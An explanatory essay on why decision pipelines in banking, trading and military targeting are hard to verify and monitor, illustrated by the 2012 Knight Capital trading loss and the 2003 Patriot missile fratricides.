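# Verifying AI systems in financial and military decisions: why pipelines of many components are hard to monitor

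## What a decision pipeline contains and what verifying it means

A decision pipeline is the chain of models, ordinary software, databases, vendors' services and people that turns raw data into an action. The models classify or predict, and the people approve the result or carry it out. Banks use these pipelines to approve card payments and loans, trading firms use them to place orders, and armed forces use them to find and select targets. A component is any part of a pipeline that can change or fail separately, such as a model, a configuration setting or a human reviewer.

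Engineers have decent methods for checking individual components, but the pipeline's final decision is much harder to check. Several organisations usually own the components, so nobody can inspect them all. The components also affect one another, so a pipeline can produce a harmful result even when every component meets its specification (a composition failure).

### From raw data to action

A customer taps a card in a shop to pay £180. The shop's terminal sends the amount, the time, a code for the type of shop and data from the card's chip to a payment processor, which passes them to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network may add its own risk score before forwarding the request to the bank that issued the card. The bank's software looks up the account and computes features, the numbers that a model takes as input, such as how much the customer has spent in the last hour and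 how far this shop is from the last one. A fraud model, often a vendor's, turns the features into a score. A set of rules compares the score with thresholds and approves the payment, declines it or requires further proof from the customer. All this usually takes a second or two. If the customer later disputes the payment, the dispute becomes a label in the data used to train the next model.

The bank's engineers can read their own feature code and thresholds, but they can't inspect the model behind the network's score. They see only a number, perhaps with a short reason code. The vendor can inspect the fraud model but may know little about what the bank does with its scores. Only the processor knows how the shop code gets filled in, and the customer sees only the word "declined".

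A proposed military target passes through a similar chain, though a slower one with more people. In a simplified version, a drone films a road, a satellite photographs the same area, and another unit intercepts radio signals. Software adds times and coordinates to the images. A detection model, typically built by a contractor, marks one object as a probable rocket launcher and gives a confidence score. Other software (in the US military, the Maven Smart System) combines the detection with maps, earlier sightings and lists of protected sites such as hospitals. An analyst decides whether to nominate the object as a target. A specialist estimates the likely civilian harm, based on the weapon's effects and records of who uses the nearby buildings. A lawyer advises, and a commander approves or refuses the strike. If the commander approves, a crew fires, and somebody assesses the damage from new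 images and adds that assessment to the databases.

The agency that runs the satellite can examine the raw images, but secrecy rules may keep them from the analyst. The contractor holds the detector's training data. Whoever maintains the building records may or may not remember when someone last checked an entry. The commander is responsible for the decision but may see only a picture, coordinates and a few lines of summary. For the commander, as for the bank, much of the pipeline consists of unseen parts, meaning components, or dependences between components, that the people responsible for the decision cannot inspect or do not know about.

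### Verification, validation, monitoring and assurance

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that the system is fit for its actual use, which includes checking that the specification is right. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, summarises them as two questions, "did we build the thing right?" and "did we build the right thing?"

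Suppose the bank's specification requires the pipeline to decline any payment over £100 with a fraud score above 900, and to answer within 300 milliseconds. A tester who replays ten thousand old payments and confirms both points has verified the pipeline. Validating it means checking whether 900 is a sensible threshold and whether customers' disputes are a good stand-in for fraud. In the military case, a tester might verify that the detector finds 95 of 100 launchers in a set of test images and locates each to within five metres. Validation would include checking whether those images resemble the terrain and season of the operation, and whether the building records are still accurate. A pipeline that directs a weapon to the exact coordinates in a database passes verification even if the database is years out of date.

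Monitoring means watching a system in use for signs that it has failed or changed. It matters because of drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that makes earlier validation out of date. For example, fraudsters change their methods, and an enemy may paint its launchers or park them under trees. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The evidence comes from all the other activities, and Dstl insists that some of it should be unfavourable, because testers who have found nothing wrong have probably not looked hard enough.

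In conventional engineering, designers break a broad requirement into precise smaller ones, test those, and use the results to make a case about how the whole system behaves. According to Dstl, this breakdown is much less precise for systems that contain AI. Requirements start out vague, and training data partly replaces them. For example, a set of labelled pictures in effect specifies what counts as a launcher, but nobody can read the pictures as a specification. Engineers can therefore have good evidence about individual components and still be unable to make a case about the whole system.

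### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, is an early account of this difficulty. It uses the software engineering metaphor of technical debt, the extra work that a quick job creates later. Ordinary software stays manageable because strict boundaries separate its components, so an engineer can change one without reading the rest. Machine learning weakens these boundaries. Teams use it where they cannot write the desired behaviour as rules, so they have no complete description of the model that other components rely on.

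The paper calls the central problem entanglement. A model takes in many features and learns how much weight to give each in the presence of the others. If the distribution of values in one feature changes, the best weights for all the rest may change too. Adding or removing a feature, or changing a learning setting or the selection of training data, can have the same effect. The paper calls this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In the card example, if the network rescales its risk score, the bank's fraud model may, when next retrained, give less weight to that score and more to the distance between shops. The old threshold of 900 would then turn away a different set of customers, even though nobody had changed the threshold or the distance feature.

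Improvements can do damage in the same way. If the network's score has always been too high, the bank's model will have learned to discount it. When the network corrects the error, the bank's model will keep discounting the score and miss fraud. Sculley and colleagues describe a related problem with ensembles, systems that combine several models. Ensembles often work well because their members make different mistakes, so a more accurate member can make the whole less accurate if its remaining mistakes overlap more with the others'. They also warn of undeclared consumers, such as a team that sets credit limits and starts using the fraud score after finding it in a log. Any change to the fraud model then changes credit limits as well.

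The paper argues from experience and does not count how often the mechanisms it describes occur. But they require little more than a learned model with several inputs, and later writers have mostly added to the list.

Much of the extension concerns agents, systems built on language models that plan several steps and call other software to carry them out. Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, point out that prompts, stored memory, tool descriptions and the graph that determines which agent hands work to which can also become entangled. A small variation in a model's output, which in earlier systems would have moved a score, can change which record an agent alters, and identical requests can lead to different sequences of actions. One of the three observed an insurer that ran separate agents for car, home and life policies one after another.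 The design was logical, but a change to one step could require the insurer to revalidate the whole chain.

Their other addition is that an organization using a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many firms build on, "rents part of the intelligence", so the vendor can change that part while the firm's own code stays the same. In *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) took 31 kinds of debt from earlier research on AI and worked out what each would become among agents, such as memories that contradict one another or one agent's error cascading through the rest. They reasoned from theory and did not collect failures, so their work suggests where failures could occur.

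### Five kinds of unseen part

Upstream data is the most ordinary kind of dependency. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a firm that switches to new product numbers but leaves the old ones in the system as a feature. The model goes on using the old numbers for some products. A year later somebody deletes the code that fills them in, and the model fails for reasons its maintainers will not find in their own code. Compilers can list what a program depends on, but tools that do this for data are far less common. One remedy is to freeze a copy of the data and replace it only after checking the new version, though the copy can go out of date in the meantime. An outdated table of word meanings does little harm, but an outdated list of protected buildings in a war could do a great deal.

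Vendors' models are the second kind, and a survey of British financial firms shows how common they are. The Bank of England, which runs the survey jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published the results on 26 October 2026 as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them answered the full set of questions. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that vendors supplied 39% of all the AI systems in the survey, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. The vendors' share was higher, at 53%, among systems of high materiality, meaning those that firms rate as mattering most to their business. In 2024 that share was 35%, only slightly above the share for all systems.

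They also know these systems less well. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of their third-party AI, compared with 77% for AI they had developed themselves; 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), used a single question to cover all of a firm's AI. Of the firms that used or planned to use AI, 46% claimed only "partial understanding" and 34% claimed complete understanding. The two editions can't show a trend because their questions were worded differently, and the regulators warn that the two groups of respondents differ. Both editions, however, attribute the lack of understanding mainly to vendors. Since firms rate their own knowledge, the 77% is better read as a measure of confidence.

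A vendor's assurance describes the tested model, which may not be the one now running. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines unannounced changes that providers make to hosted systems: new weights, a revised system prompt, a different safety filter, or a rule that routes some requests to another model. The study scored the public documentation of nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offer dated or numbered model names, but only two publish a central list showing which dated version a general name currently refers to. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them is the one in the safety report. One author did the scoring, using only public material, and a large bank may well get more information by contract.

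Other researchers have detected such changes from outside. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They requested one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, along with the log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each candidate token. These numbers vary between requests, so they compared averages across two periods and calculated how often chance alone would produce so large a gap. They found 37 probable changes in 29 of the models. The test can detect a single step of further training, and an hourly check costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. It cannot show whether a bank's fraud decisions have got worse. It also requires a provider that returns log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter,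 a gateway to many providers, did so.

Connecting code and settings make up the third kind. Sculley and colleagues estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of the models. Settings can take up more lines than the program itself, and they accumulate exceptions. For example, one feature may have wrong values for three days in September, another may not exist before October, and a third may be missing in live use and need two substitutes. Reviewers who read every line of code may still approve settings without reading them.

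Prompts are now among a pipeline's settings. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) lists prompts with no owner and no tests, phrases whose purpose everyone has forgotten, and wording that works only with one version of one model. It cites a study by Aljohani and Do, who searched more than 93,000 files of code that calls language models for problems that developers had admitted in their comments. Among the problems specific to language models, those involving prompts formed the largest group. The search could find only problems that developers had noticed and written down.

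Feedback from past decisions is harder to see because it passes through the outside world. A bank that declines a payment seldom learns whether it was legitimate, so the bank's next model trains mostly on payments that the last model approved. The bank can correct for this by approving a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise decline and accepting some fraud. Armed forces cannot run a comparable experiment. If a damage assessment records a destroyed building as an enemy position because the targeting file described it as one, the error goes back into the database as apparent confirmation. Sculley and colleagues add that feedback loops can also connect systems whose owners have no contact with each other. For example, a bug in one investment company's stock-market model may shift prices and so change the trades that another company's model makes.

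The last kind is what human reviewers do in practice. The person assigned to check the pipeline's result has little time and is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. An analyst with 400 alerts in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. The log will show 400 decisions, but not which files the analyst read and which they only clicked through. Managers can test how well analysts check by adding known bad cases to the queue and counting how many they miss, as airport security services do with fake weapons in X-ray images. Firms rely heavily on human review. In the Bank and FCA survey, as DIGIT reports, 80% of the firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents that act with broad autonomy. Most firms use them to support a human decision, and 22% have agents that need a person's approval for certain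 actions.

### Stages, configurations and false alarms

Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly a pipeline outgrows component-by-component checking. Suppose that ten stages are each right 99% of the time and that their errors are independent, so that a mistake at one stage makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all ten are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times:

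0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

Roughly one decision in ten contains an error somewhere.

If each of the ten stages is right 99% of the time in use, this figure stays between 90% and 99% however their errors depend on one another. It is 99% when every stage fails on the same 1% of cases, and 90% when no two stages fail on the same case. Shared errors are therefore a mild advantage in a chain where every stage has to be right. They are harmful when one component (a guard) exists to catch another's mistakes, because a guard that fails on the same cases as the component it checks catches nothing. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault, such as a bad shared input, defeats several safeguards at once.

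The 99% figure may not hold in a pipeline, because testers usually measure it on clean inputs, while each stage in a pipeline receives whatever the previous stage sends. If faulty input cuts one stage's accuracy to 80% and the other nine stay at 99%, the chance that all ten are right falls to 73%. If every stage drops to 95%, it falls to 60%. Testing each stage separately on clean data would not reveal either drop. The chance that all stages are right also differs from the chance that the decision is right, because stages can each meet a specification that is wrong, and some errors are harmless or cancel out.

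A pipeline of ten components has 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs that might interact. If each component exists in three versions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible configurations, and testing each one for a minute would take 41 days. Dstl warns that a test mainly builds confidence in the particular combination of algorithm, data and hardware tested, and that testers must test again whenever any of these changes.

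How much testing a pipeline needs depends on how its components interact. If they did not interact at all, testers could simply check the 30 component versions separately. If interactions never went beyond pairs, fewer than twenty well-chosen configurations would include every pairing of versions. Entanglement leaves both shortcuts unjustified, because in a learned system nobody can guarantee that an effect needs only two components to appear. Some dependence does reduce the number of configurations. If a vendor releases two of the ten components only as matched sets, the total falls from 59,049 to 19,683. Without that restriction, a silent update that adds a fourth version of one component raises the total to 78,732. The pipeline runs in only one of these configurations at a time, but its owner has to know which one. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) traces the difficulty to hosted models,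 which can behave differently under the same name and at the same address, whereas users of ordinary software libraries adopt a new version deliberately.

If testing in advance cannot cover everything, monitoring has to take up the rest. Sculley and colleagues suggest where to begin. Operators can compare the share of cases that a model labels as fraud with the share that turns out to be fraud, set limits on how many actions a system may take before an alarm sounds, and watch the upstream sources of data. A large pipeline soon has hundreds of such monitors. Two hundred independent ones, each of which gives a false alarm on 1% of days, produce at least one false alarm on

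1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87% of days. To bring that down to 5%, the operators would have to set each monitor so that it gives a false alarm on only one day in about 3,900, and monitors that insensitive miss slow drift.

When monitors' false alarms are correlated, they still average two a day, but more of them arrive together. If all 200 monitors responded to the same noise, 99% of days would be quiet and all 200 alarms would go off on the other 1%. Real pipelines fall between this case and full independence, because many monitors draw on the same few feeds. Forty alarms at once may mean forty faults, one broken feed or nothing at all, and the staff who must work out which may already have dealt with false alarms on most days that week. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms in the full survey have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half report any ongoing monitoring.

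## Knight Capital, 2012: a forgotten component in a trading system

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American brokerage, made millions of unintended trades and lost more than $460 million. The software responsible contained no AI, but the case is useful for understanding decision pipelines because the regulator published a full technical account of the failure.

That account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings. The firm's trades made up about a tenth of all trading in American-listed shares.

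### Eight servers and a reused flag

Knight's order router, SMARS, was the last component before the market. It received "parent" orders from the rest of Knight's trading platform, split them into "child" orders and sent those to exchanges and other trading venues. Copies of it ran on eight servers.

Knight stopped using Power Peg, one of the router's functions, in 2003 but left its code on the servers, where an order could still activate it. A counter added up the shares already traded for each parent order, and Power Peg used it to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. If activated after that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was complete, but the fault did no harm while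 Power Peg stayed inactive.

In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part. The code reused an old flag, a yes/no setting sent with an order. "Yes" had once switched on the Power Peg function and would now switch on the new one. Knight meant to delete Power Peg in the same update, which would have left the flag with a single meaning.

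Knight installed the update on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The flag now activated the new programme on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

### Why the eighth server kept sending orders

The exchange's programme started on 1 August. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag activated Power Peg, which began sending child orders to the market.

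If a customer ordered 500 shares, a working router would send child orders until it had bought 500. Power Peg had no running total to compare with the size of the order, so it kept buying past 500. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it had no connection that would pass this on to the router.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight averaged nearly 19,000 trades per customer order and about 1,500 trades a second. It was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions.

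The SEC found that in 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of all trading during those minutes and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of these, Knight did more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

Knight's own shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). A rival, Getco, helped rescue the firm and merged with it in 2013.

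### The 97 emails and the attempted repair

Knight had some warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, the router was processing a separate batch of orders for pre-market trading, and an internal system began sending automatic emails about those orders. The emails named SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30, the system had sent 97 of these emails to a group of employees.

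Nobody acted on the emails before trading started or used them to diagnose the problem afterward. Knight had not designed this type of message as an alert, and the staff who received such messages generally did not read them. The wording would not have helped much either, because it described a function retired nine years earlier as disabled, which is what a reader would expect.

John Allspaw, an engineer who specialises in how organisations learn from failures, argues in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) that it is easy to judge these employees too harshly. He points out that missed warning signs can be found after every outage, and he asks whether Knight's system had sent such emails before and whether the recipients had any reason to trust them. The SEC's order doesn't answer either question. If similar messages arrived on ordinary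 days, as false alarms do in any firm with hundreds of monitors, the employees were used to ignoring them and had never had a problem as a result.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in the 33 Account, where Knight temporarily held several kinds of positions, including trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled order. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where these had come from. They relied on a monitoring tool, PMON, that raised no automatic alerts and did not show the limit for each account, so users had to know the limits already. PMON's reports were also late and inaccurate when trading was heavy, as it was that morning.

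Technicians searched for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. This made the problem worse because incoming orders still carried the flag, which without the new code activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

The Kitchen Soap essay defends this decision too, since most engineers would try going back to the last version that worked. But the old version had worked only because nothing was activating Power Peg. Knight restored the old code and left the new orders as they were, a combination nobody had tested. To undo the update safely, the technicians also needed to stop the flagged orders.

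### What the market access rule required

Knight was already subject to SEC Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, which was intended to contain this kind of accident. The rule covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar venue. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, a few months after the Flash Crash, and firms had to start complying in July 2011.

The reasoning is in the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the document that introduced the rule. It includes a worked example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm takes two minutes to notice, the algorithm will have sent

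1,000 × 120 = 120,000 orders, worth 120,000 × 300 × $20 = $720 million.

People cannot react fast enough to prevent this, so the rule requires automatic controls that act before an order reaches the market. One control must reject orders that would put a customer or the whole firm over a preset financial limit. Another must reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they seem to be duplicates.

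Some firms asked the SEC to let them count completed trades against the limit instead of orders sent. The SEC refused, because a firm can take on large commitments before its trades are complete. It did let firms give less weight to orders unlikely to result in a trade, provided they kept checking the model behind that estimate. The rule also requires a written description of the controls, a review at least once a year and an annual certificate from the chief executive.

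Most of Knight's many controls checked orders before they reached the router. At that point the 212 orders were small and legitimate, so there was nothing to catch. Knight had no adequate check on what the router sent out. One control did limit the prices of the router's child orders, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the exchange's opening auction, as all 212 were.

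Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. They grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have taken effect almost at once.

Knight's reviews had missed these problems. The SEC found that before the rule took effect, Knight's staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. This verified the controls without validating them, because staff did not ask whether they were the right controls or what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, one trading desk went on using test data after a weekend exercise, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether other systems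 could also send mistaken orders. Knight's written description of its controls omitted the same desk until July 2012.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The settlement was the SEC's first under the rule. Daniel Hawke, head of the SEC's market abuse unit, said in the announcement that brokers should ask, for every component, what would happen if it malfunctioned (SEC, 2013).

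### Which checks would have caught the fault

Most component tests would have passed. The new code worked on all seven servers that had it. The eighth server's old code could still handle orders without the flag, and nothing about the 212 orders would have made the controls in front of the router reject them. Only a test of Power Peg itself, which Knight had no plans to use again, would have failed at any time since 2005.

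Knight is an imperfect example of a composition failure because one of its components, Power Peg, was itself broken. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineering professor who studies accidents, has remarked that in many of them "each individual component worked exactly the way it was expected to work". Allspaw's Kitchen Soap essay applies her remark to Knight. It is true of most of Knight's components, but Power Peg had lost the ability to stop. Power Peg was also unseen, and Sculley and colleagues cite the case to warn about old code that nobody has removed.

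A deployment check would have been the easiest remedy. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server and prevented the incident. Software that compares the code on all eight servers would be more reliable than a second technician, who might be misled by the same sign as the first. However, both checks catch only installation mistakes, so they would have missed a fault in code that Knight had installed correctly on all eight servers.

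An inventory of live code might have led Knight to delete Power Peg in 2003 or retest it in 2005, and it would have shown that the flag already had a meaning. But inventories are hard to keep, and Allspaw doubts that many engineers could list every path through their own software. Knight would not have needed one here if it had chosen a new flag, which the old code would probably have ignored.

Comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it would have exposed the fault within seconds, whatever its cause. The SEC cited this comparison as an example of the controls Knight lacked.

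A firm-wide limit on positions requires even less knowledge of the system. It would have capped the damage, though it would not have prevented the fault. With a limit of $100 million, for example, and positions growing at that morning's average rate, trading would have stopped after about 40 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million. The loss could have differed considerably from this estimate because the trades did not arrive at a steady rate, but it would almost certainly have been a small fraction of the $460 million Knight actually lost.

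Allspaw would object to this reasoning. In his view, the SEC's order compares Knight's conduct with a set of rules and can't explain the accident, because it leaves out why each decision made sense to the people who made it. For instance, nobody outside Knight knows why the technician believed that all eight servers had the new code. He is right that the order is a poor guide to how the mistakes happened. His objection is weaker against hard limits. A commenter on the Kitchen Soap essay, JC, replied that the SEC had required independent limits years before the accident, so the case for them doesn't depend on hindsight. Allspaw answered that the rule only requires "appropriate" limits, and that ten trading firms would define the word in ten different ways.

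Regulators and firms had the same difficulty with kill switches, which cut a firm off from the market when its trading passes a set level. By late September 2012, Markets Media reported, the four largest American stock exchanges were ready to introduce them. A switch at the exchange does not depend on the broker's own software. *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, reports that panellists at an SEC meeting in October all supported kill switches but could not agree on a design. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool might be best. The panellists wanted several layers of thresholds, and time to explain themselves before anyone cut them off. BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren't a "big red easy button"* quotes a participant who worried that an automatic switch could itself destabilise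 the market.

Choosing a limit still takes judgement, because one that is too low blocks legitimate business and one that is too high gives no protection. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff therefore expect a firm to be able to show why it chose its figure and how that figure meaningfully limits its exposure.

FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, still finds firms with unreasonable limits, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* describes a settlement, with an $85,000 fine, over controls at TD Securities and a firm it had absorbed, covering the period from November 2021 to April 2026. One control, based on a stock's average daily trading volume, was set too high to be of much use. Others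 were "soft blocks", which a trader can override, and until July 2025 the firm had no proper system for recording and reviewing the overrides.

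## Patriot missile batteries, 2003: automated classification and friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is an air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as hostile. Like Knight's router, it followed rules written by programmers rather than learned from data. The losses are relevant to AI because official inquiries traced how the radar, the rules, the aircraft's equipment, the communications and the crew affected one another.

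Two of these inquiries published summaries. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) covers the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the loss of a British Tornado. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole war and considered its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage.

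### From radar track to launch

A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew sits. The radar follows an object and produces a track. Software compares the track with criteria for target types such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The battery also sends a radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The two kinds of IFF that mattered in Iraq were Mode 4, which is encrypted, and Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used. A data link to battalion headquarters should supply the codes and a wider picture of the airspace. The crew sees the software's conclusion as a symbol on a screen.

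*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes, which determine what happens next. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, that the automatic logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is far more air traffic that it could mistake for a missile. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

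### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2:48 a.m. local time, a Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile on their screen, coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

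The radar had tracked a real object, and the software had applied its criteria as written. But the criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The RAF inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. This was a failure of validation, because the software would have passed verification against criteria that were wrong for this war.

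The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had checked Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The crew did not know about the fault, so they could not use the procedures for returning without working IFF.

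Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 IFF codes into the battery. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought this might have made the codes harder to get, and that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems*, an MIT thesis supervised by Nancy Leveson, McCarthy (2013) points out that this left the battery with only Mode 4 to identify aircraft. The radio relay was too slow for the crew to consult headquarters in the time they had. McCarthy calls Mode 1 a double-check on Mode 4, but it may have been a weak one, because if the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, Mode 1 would have gone unanswered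 too.

The software treated the lack of an IFF response as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so the fault that removed the Tornado's protection also helped to classify it as a missile. To the crew, the missile symbol and the missing reply would have looked like two separate pieces of evidence, although the symbol partly depended on the missing reply.

US Central Command investigated separately. Its officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF inquiry listed the Tornado's IFF as only one of eight contributory factors. Its list is more useful because any large air force has to expect some IFF sets to fail.

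### The F/A-18, 2 April

Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it, causing no casualties. Commanders had become warier of Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley reports that they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone readied a launcher.

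On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from central Iraq. According to Central Command's findings, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile, and the air defence command centre labelled its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops under its protection. Each report made the operators at both batteries and the command centre more confident that they were tracking a missile.

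The reports may well have had the same cause. In *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, Ding explains that when Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" of nonexistent ballistic missiles. Hawley also attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. If they are right, the second battery's report confirmed very little, because the same interference could have misled both batteries. This would be a common-cause failure, which the operators had no way to see on their screens.

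According to Hawley, the officer directing the engagement then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile's own seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, detected White's aircraft instead and guided the missile into it. The standby arrangement had changed the effect of a familiar order, much as Knight's update changed that of a familiar flag.

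According to The Washington Post, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The two versions may describe the same order, since Hawley calls it tantamount to an order to engage. They differ more on blame. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, whereas Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. The Defense Science Board cautions that investigators often lacked the data to establish exactly what had failed.

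### Rare errors among millions of observations

The task force pointed out that even very unlikely errors were to be expected in a war of this size. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and there were some 60 Patriot fire units. If every unit had observed every flight once, that would have made

41,000 × 60 = 2.46 million observations.

Not every unit was near every flight, but a unit could observe the same flight repeatedly, and the task force put the possible total "in the millions". Suppose that the system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million observations and that there are three million independent observations. It will then make three such mistakes on average, and the chance of at least one is

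1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Real errors are not independent. An aircraft with a broken identification friend or foe (IFF) system does not answer any battery it passes, so the mistakes concentrate on a few flights.

Patriot shot down two of about 41,000 friendly flights, or one in 20,500. The record looks much worse from the control station, because Patriot fired in only 11 engagements, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of its engagements were mistakes. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate per flight produced a large share of false targets. The nine real targets were all ballistic missiles, and the one supposed anti-radiation missile that Patriot engaged was the Tornado.

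### What testing had and had not shown

No test range could have measured an error rate this low. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million independent observations without a mistake. If the true rate is one in a million, flying friendly aircraft past a battery a thousand times gives testers a 0.1% chance of seeing an error.

The tests also left out interactions between batteries. The Pentagon's test office reported in its 2004 review, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, that it had only one suitable simulator during the main operational test, so it could test only one battery at a time. This setup could not reproduce ghost tracks that depend on several radars, or two batteries reinforcing each other's mistakes. The office asked for one or two more simulators and for tests during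 large exercises with many types of aircraft. It repeated these requests a year later in *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* and also called for simulations with realistic numbers of friendly aircraft.

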